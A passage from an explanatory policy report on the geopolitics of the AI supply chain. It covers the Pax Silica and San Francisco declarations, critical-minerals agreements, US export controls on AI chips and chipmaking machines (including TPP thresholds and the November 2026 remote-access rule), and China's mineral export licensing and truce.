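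Resources for the Future doubts that coordination will hold without enforcement. If members agree on a common minimum price, each can win customers by quietly undercutting the others. Partners also compete for the same supply. In March 2026, for example, a revised contract between Lynas and its Japanese backers reserved 75% of the company's heavy rare-earth oxides for Japanese industry. This makes Japan's supply more secure but leaves less for the other partners.

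Pax Silica covers more of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. The EU is one of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The signatories are sometimes confused with a list of 35 countries from a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

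On 15 November 2026, ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes materials, software and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's protective policies.

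The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial and logistics hubs, and technology security. Important absentees include Taiwan and all EU members, among them the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how it will be implemented. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but the small news site could not tell from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

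Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Critics see the lack of structure as a weakness. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it excludes Canada and Mexico. In China, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily describes the signatories as an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The group is exclusive, but any blockade comes from national export laws, most of which predate Pax Silica.

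Most bilateral minerals deals are no more binding. *Mapping U.S. Critical Mineral International Agreements* (Rooper, 2026) describes the arrangements the United States has made since late 2025 as "nonbinding frameworks" that let it test ideas for later negotiations. Most of those in Southeast Asia oblige neither side to provide finance, transfer technology or change who owns the refineries, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *US Resource Partnerships in Southeast Asia*. A US agreement with the Democratic Republic of Congo is an exception, which *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth* describes as binding.

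Governments can sign such texts quickly and usually without a vote in parliament, but the texts give partners little protection from each other. *Trump Administration Critical Minerals Partnerships* (Gray, 2026) warns that US tariffs could hit the processing in partner countries that the US agreements are meant to encourage. Enforceable duties come instead from national laws and commercial contracts.

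### Taiwan, India and the Gulf states

Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), but it has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Its position is closer to an observer's. In January 2026 it endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States. Taiwan has probably not signed because most signatories do not recognise it as a state and China objects when they treat it as one.

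Relying on a trusted supplier can still be risky. A Chinese blockade or an earthquake could cut off Taiwan's chips, even though Washington doesn't fear that Taiwan would withhold them. The Trump administration therefore wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, which Taiwan's government calls impossible. The Stimson Center finds that this pressure has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. Many Taiwanese see the world's need for their chips as a reason for Washington to defend them, and each new factory in Arizona slightly weakens that reason.

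By April 2026, Qatar had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but the war in Iran had halted its helium production. Trust is a judgement about a supplier's intentions, and even a willing supplier that has signed a declaration can be unable to deliver.

Washington also grants trust to the Gulf states in return for specific conduct. The UAE offers capital, cheap energy and sites for data centres, but has close commercial ties with China. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had begun to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese shareholdings before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US government approved a large sale of Nvidia chips to G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. Willingness to apply controls seems to have mattered more here than democracy or labour standards.

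India was not among Pax Silica's first signatories but joined within months and signed at San Francisco too. It shares the group's wariness of China but not its members' general outlook. It buys Russian oil and belongs to BRICS, which includes Russia and China. In June 2025 the Indian government reportedly told its state-owned miner, IREL, to suspend rare-earth exports to Japan and keep the material for Indian industry. Governments facing a shortage usually supply their own factories first, even when they have no quarrel with the buyer.

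### Singapore, partner and licensed destination

On 16 November 2026, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips there. The rule also covers Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and takes effect 90 days after its official publication. The department's reason was that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

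The rule exempts chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent, provided they meet reporting requirements (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier system. Amazon could equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor there would need one. Because the exemption depends on who owns the company, Singapore's signature does not affect it.

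US officials were worried about firms such as Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of buying Nvidia chips and re-routing them to China. They also objected to data centres in the region that rented computing power to Chinese companies, which was legal until the new rule. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explains the gap by saying that most chips sold through Singapore go straight to buyers elsewhere. This is plausible, since companies often bill in one country and deliver in another, but it doesn't establish where the chips ended up.

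Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against firms that use the country to evade them and could help US officials carry out checks. It had helped with such checks in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology.

A licence requirement still allows approved exports, and the San Francisco signatories had called for stronger enforcement of national rules. A trustworthy government can also have untrustworthy companies on its territory. Still, Pax Silica's founding text contains a promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. If Singaporean companies wait months for licences while American ones don't, other small states will have less reason to sign.

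### What producer countries want

Countries that mine critical minerals complain that their partners care more about securing supply than about helping them develop. In *Critical minerals agreements*, a study for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research institute, Cotula, Bulman and colleagues (2026) mapped 114 agreements concluded between 2021 and 2026. They studied 29 in depth, checking how each dealt with investment, offtake, local processing, revenue, skills, and social and environmental protection. They warn that agreements may put large economies' supply security ahead of producers' development and of protections for people and nature.

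The study is better evidence of what governments promise than of what happens at the mines. Secrecy also limits it, as half of the deals are secret according to IIED's announcement, *Scramble for critical minerals sees uneven protections for nature and human rights*. CCSI (2025), a Columbia University centre, mapped negotiations that were still under way and found them scattered and often confidential. Secret terms could be better for producer countries than the published ones, but those countries' citizens cannot check.

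Researchers disagree about how much bargaining power mineral-producing countries have. In *Critical minerals diplomacy and the DRC*, Cotula, Okenda and colleagues (2026) argue that weak economic governance and unequal power limit what the Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest cobalt miner, can demand, even though it has agreements with the United States, China and the EU and should be able to play them off against each other. They recommend a clearer mining strategy and closer coordination with other producers. *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth* is more optimistic and cites Zambia's reported rejection of conditions the United States proposed.

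Indonesia got much of what other producing countries want by banning exports of raw nickel ore in 2020. Companies that needed the ore had to refine it in Indonesia, and Chinese firms built most of the plants. The EU challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won the first ruling in 2022, which Indonesia appealed. That challenge gives producing countries reason to be wary when European governments promise to support local industry.

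The G7 made that promise at Evian. Its leaders committed to building processing capacity with partner countries, "including by supporting local value creation", and to coordinating their development banks and export credit agencies better. They also want poorer countries to earn more from recycling and reprocessing mining waste. The two sides' interests overlap, because a refinery in Zambia would reduce dependence on China just as one in Texas would. But the leaders set no numerical target for local value creation, although they set a percentage and a date for their own supply. Some of their plans also compete with the producers' plans. The EU, for example, wants to do 40% of its processing at home by 2030.

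Better treatment of local people could help buyers as well. Chatham House's *Critical minerals need secure supply chains* (2026) notes that more than half of the world's critical minerals lie under or near Indigenous lands, and that protests have already interrupted production. The same risk applies to factories and data centres. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that while ministers were signing the declaration in San Francisco, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, another Pax Silica country, were protesting against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

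## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

Companies in Singapore now need US licences for AI chips under rules that began in 2022 with controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licence applications. The United States can control AI chips largely on its own because Nvidia and AMD are American. To control chipmaking machines, it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules are narrower.

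### Items, uses and users

Item-based export controls depend on a product's technical characteristics. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, needs a licence for export to China because its computing power exceeds a published limit. The same requirement applies whether the Chinese buyer is a university that wants the chip for weather forecasts or an arms manufacturer.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. Since November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to send H100 chips even to Norway if it knows they will go into a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The exporter would not need a licence if the data centre served only Norwegian companies.

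End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's Norwegian subsidiary, even if the subsidiary uses the chips only in Norway. The requirement dates from November 2023 and also covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or the other countries in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes Russia and Iran.

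A licence requirement can be more or less strict depending on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses almost all of them. Under "case-by-case" review, it starts with no presumption for or against approval and may attach conditions to the licence.

### How to score a chip

The main US measure of a chip is its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

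MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which the formula counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Most AI chips work at several bit lengths, and the highest score counts. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same.

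Nvidia's specification for the H100 (the SXM version, for large servers) gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. But that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and the rule counts performance without it, which is half as much. Nvidia also counts multiplying and adding separately, so 1,979 trillion operations are 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

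TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes. Without this measure, a designer could split a powerful processor into several small chips that each scored below the limit. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a performance density of about 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

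| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lower |

Exporters could send many lower-category chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. They needed a licence for upper-category chips.

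TPP indicates fairly well how quickly a chip can train a model, but less well how quickly it can run one. The speed of running a model often depends on how fast the chip can read data from memory, which the TPP formula leaves out.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

Under the first version of the controls, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 needed one because it scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

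In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to prevent resale to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell outside both controlled categories because it scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and had a density of about 2.9. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running models.

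In its last days, the Biden administration tried a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries remained shut out, and most other countries faced a cap on purchases. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of the most advanced closed AI models.

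Chip companies and many partner governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

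### Licences in return for revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the speed of the chip's memory and connections. BIS can impose such a requirement on one company's product without changing the published thresholds. By August, President Trump had agreed to grant licences for the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the revenue from their sales in China.

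The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also raised little money. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200. This chip has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so it also scores 15,832, almost seven times the H20's score. The government's share rose to 25%.

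On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

Exporters must certify that:

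- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports to China will not delay any American customer's order
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what American users have received
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States

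The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China must first enter the United States to be tested, and they incur a 25% tariff on entry ($5,000 on a chip with a customs value of $20,000). The administration probably chose an import tariff because it avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

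The easier policy applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence to ship the same chip directly from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre in another country.

### Approved, bought and delivered

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the publication of the government's licence records for China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the approved buyers were added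 only after BIS had approved their licences. Under the 50% cap, the makers could ship every approved chip only if they had supplied about 1.76 million of the same models to American users.

Approvals are a poor measure of how many AI chips China has received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

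Beijing had become the main obstacle. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent bring in a limited number of H200s under its own case-by-case import licences, but most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hong Kong would satisfy both governments' conditions because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

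Nvidia's accounts suggest a much smaller number than the 600,000 chips Reuters reported. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the Reuters figure is too high.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. In early December, US licensing policy still allowed H200 exports with a licence, but Nvidia was not shipping any. Licence applications for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200, still faced a presumption of denial.

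### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can often rent one. It sends its data to a foreign data centre, trains a model there and downloads the result, and no chip crosses the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing controls. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. (US regulations now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.)

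The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, on 19 November. The 90-day delay mentioned in early news reports applies only to data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to the companies concerned. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue.

The rule requires a licence for exports to Singapore and four other countries, except for companies with a US headquarters or parent. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

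The data-centre control applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so exporters cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews licence applications under this control case by case.

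Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 758 such chips would need 153 days to do the same work. A Chinese company could therefore rent, without a licence, enough computing power to train a strong model of that period, but it would struggle to compete with today's largest training runs. The 150,000 H200 chips approved for Tencent have almost 200 times as much computing power as the threshold.

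Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network, count as one towards the threshold. Suppose a Japanese operator rents 300 H100s to a Chinese carmaker at each of three sites. If the sites are linked, they count as 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP, and the operator's supplier needs a licence. The supplier doesn't need one if the sites are unlinked, because each then counts as only 4.7 million TPP. Operators therefore have an incentive to leave the sites that serve a Chinese customer unlinked.

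The control also covers later changes of use. An operator that buys 1,000 H100s for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese company needs its own licence for the change, even if nobody planned it when the chips arrived. The control still applies if the chips are inside foreign-made servers.

American ownership removes the country requirement but not the data-centre one. Chips for an Amazon data centre in Malaysia would still need a licence if Amazon planned to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company. The control probably doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported.

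BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could be difficult to enforce because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and an exporter would need to trust the operator's records to know how they were used.

Foundries and packaging companies also face stricter checks. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which exports need a licence. This will make it harder for a Chinese design company to have an AI chip made abroad by describing it as something else.

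BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster expects objections to the threshold and the treatment of linked sites. It also thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

| Shipment | US policy in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker AI chip, from the United States to China | Case by case, with conditions |
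| The same chip, from another country to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chip to a Chinese-owned company in another country | Presumption of denial |
| B200 or other chip above the January limits, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for a data centre renting over 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Case by case |
| Advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the user has a US headquarters or parent |

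On paper, ByteDance can now get a licence for H200s in Beijing more easily than for its own H200s in Malaysia. This may be because chips sold under the January policy are subject to a tariff and agreed conditions, while chips shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia are subject to neither.

### Why machine controls need allies

China could replace imported AI chips by making its own, so the United States also restricts exports of the machines used to make them. If the United States acted alone, Chinese factories could buy more etching machines from Tokyo Electron and continue to buy lithography machines from ASML, which has no American competitor. American companies would lose sales, with relatively little effect on China.

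The October 2022 rule nevertheless took effect without matching controls from the allies. It required licences for listed American machines, and for almost any American item going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. It also required Americans to get permission before helping such a factory, and many engineers left their jobs in China within days. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to introduce their own controls.

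The Dutch government had already kept ASML from sending EUV machines to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the most advanced "immersion" machines as well. These are deep-ultraviolet machines that print finer lines by using a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can use them to make quite advanced chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times.

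The Dutch and American limits at first differed on overlay, the error in placing one chip layer on top of another. The Dutch controlled immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, while the United States also controlled those up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. Some older ASML models therefore needed an American licence but not a Dutch one until September 2024, when the Netherlands took over their licensing.

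Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Its rule does not name China. Exporters need a licence for most destinations, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and territories.

The American rules are still broader. The Dutch and Japanese controls mainly cover listed machines, while the American ones also depend on what the factory makes and who owns it. Neither ally forbids its citizens to work for advanced Chinese factories, and ASML can still maintain many of the machines it has sold in China. The United States could extend its own law to foreign machines that contain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) did this for more types of equipment, but exempted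 machines from Japan and the Netherlands to preserve their cooperation.

### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK hynix has memory plants in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC has a foundry in Nanjing. All these plants depend on American machines and spare parts. Applying the 2022 rule strictly would have hurt companies that the United States wanted as partners, so the US government gave them temporary permission and later made them "validated end users". This status let suppliers send approved equipment to named factories without a separate licence each time.

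In 2025 the Trump administration ended the status with effect from 31 December and replaced it with annual licences for 2026. The policy was to let the factories keep operating but not expand or upgrade their technology. A memory factory that cannot upgrade becomes uncompetitive over time, so the policy may slowly push the companies out of China. Annual licences also let Washington ask Seoul and Taipei for something in return each year.

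### The bills before Congress

Many members of Congress want to close the remaining gap between the American and allied rules. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give allies 150 days to adopt the American standards, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) reports that the bill could stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China and from supplying parts and repairs for those already there.

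The restriction on servicing might have a quicker effect than a ban on sales. A sales ban would not stop the many immersion machines China has already bought, but those machines need regular maintenance and parts that Chinese companies cannot yet fully supply.

Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, argues that keeping the machines out of China is necessary to slow its chip industry. The Dutch government and parliament object that the bill overrides their right to set export policy. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, wants allies to settle controls through consultation. ASML makes about 20% of its sales in China, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut its 2028 revenue by 10%. The company says a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines, which may be true even though ASML has an obvious interest in saying so.

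Supporters attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The negotiated text appeared on 8 December and includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). It also includes the Chip Security Act, which as introduced would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and the AI Overwatch Act, which as introduced would let Congress review and block large chip sales. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill. That day, ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against the machine controls.

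## China's export licences for critical minerals

China controls mineral exports much as the United States controls chip exports. Exporters need a licence, which officials can grant or refuse. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the system. Since 2023 it has extended licensing from two minor metals to fifteen, plus graphite. A truce with the United States has paused some of China's controls, but not the licences for dysprosium and terbium, which matter most to magnet makers.

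### How an exporter gets a licence

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires a licence to export anything on a published control list. Exporters also need one for unlisted goods if they know, or should know, that the goods may endanger China's security or interests, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism. The State Council, China's cabinet, set the licensing procedure for dual-use goods in its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024).

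If a German maker of car motors orders magnets containing dysprosium from a factory in Ningbo, the factory must apply to MOFCOM for the export licence. It submits the contract, a technical description or test report, identity papers for its managers, and documents certifying who will use the magnets and for what. The German company must promise not to change that use, or pass the magnets to anyone else, without MOFCOM's permission. MOFCOM may also ask for certification from the German government, inspect the motor plant, and demand any "other materials" it wants.

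In 2025 foreign companies complained that officials were asking for photographs of products, details of production and the names of customers. Some of this is reasonable, because a ministry can't rule out military use without knowing who the user is. But MOFCOM also learns from the files which foreign factories depend most on Chinese magnets. This is the informational advantage that Farrell and Newman described.

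MOFCOM weighs the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user, the exporter's record, China's international obligations and its "national security and interest", a criterion broad enough to justify almost any decision. A refused applicant can ask for an administrative review, but the National People's Congress made the result final. An exporter who ships 1 million yuan's worth of magnets (about $147,000) without a licence faces a fine of 5 to 10 million yuan and possibly prosecution.

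The regulation gives MOFCOM 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on an application. The count starts when MOFCOM accepts the application, not when the exporter sends it, and excludes time spent on expert advice, technical identification and site inspections. No limit applies if the case goes up to the State Council, or if the buyer is on a watchlist of companies that failed to cooperate with earlier checks. An application can therefore take many months without MOFCOM breaking its own rules.

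A single licence covers one shipment of one item to one end user and lasts up to a year, while a general licence covers repeated shipments to one or more end users for up to three years. A magnet factory that ships to ten foreign customers every month needs 120 single licences a year, but one general licence could cover them all. To qualify for a general licence, the exporter needs a working compliance system, a record of exporting the item, and fairly stable customers. General licences speed up deliveries, but MOFCOM can suspend them if it decides that circumstances have changed, so buyers still have no guarantee of supply.

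### Licences, quotas and bans

A quota limits the total export quantity, as China's rare-earth quotas did in 2010. A ban sets the quantity at zero, for everyone or for a particular country or user, while a licence requirement sets no quantity.

If foreign buyers want 100 tonnes of a metal and the quota is 60, they know they need to find 40 tonnes elsewhere and can start looking. Under licensing, exports could be anything from zero to 100 tonnes, and nobody outside the ministry knows the figure in advance. Licensing also lets officials approve exports to a carmaker and refuse them to a missile maker, which a simple quota can't do.

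MOFCOM says that its controls are not bans and that it approves applications for legitimate civilian use. This accurately describes the law, but the ministry can hold exports to 60 tonnes without announcing a quota if it processes applications slowly enough.

### From gallium to the October 2025 package

China began licensing gallium and germanium exports on 1 August 2023, a month after the Netherlands published its controls on immersion lithography machines. Graphite followed in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024. These requirements applied to every destination.

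On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, MOFCOM issued Announcement 46, its first measure of this kind aimed at one country. 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints the text. The first clause bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, MOFCOM will "in principle" refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will examine the users of graphite more strictly. "In principle" leaves room for exceptions, so the refusal rule is a near-ban, similar to the American presumption of denial.

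In February 2025, China began requiring export licences for five more metals (tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium). On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it added samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The April controls also cover samarium-cobalt magnets and any magnets containing dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium magnets without dysprosium or terbium need no licence.

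The package of 9 October 2025 went much further, adding five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and equipment and know-how for processing rare earths. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), it also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. One notice covered foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of the value. Most of the package was to take effect on 8 November, but China suspended it the day before.

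China has since added more country-specific measures. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users and for any use that would strengthen Japan's forces (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026, *中国出口管制的常态化演进*).

### The truce and its two end dates

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China carried out its side through two pauses.

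On 7 November 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the six notices of the October package until 10 November 2026. Two days later, the ministry's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended the near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (the second clause of Announcement 46) until 27 November 2026.

China has since extended both pauses by two months. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October package to 10 January 2027. The extension covers the same six notices, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). A MOFCOM notice dated 23 November, reproduced in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), continues the pause on the near-ban from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. That pause ends 17 days after the other, though some news reports give 10 January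 as the end of the whole truce.

| Control | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Licences for graphite | December 2023 | In force |
| Licences for antimony | September 2024 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Paused to 27 January 2027 |
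| Licences for tungsten and four other metals | February 2025 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| October package: five more rare earths, technology, foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Paused to 10 January 2027 |

Neither pause removes the older licence requirements. *中国商務部による輸出管理条例等に基づく米国向けの両用品目に対する輸出管理の強化について* (2024), which the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC updated after the truce, notes that exporters of gallium to the United States still need a licence and may not supply the American military. The April 2025 licence requirements are not part of either pause, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that they remain in force.

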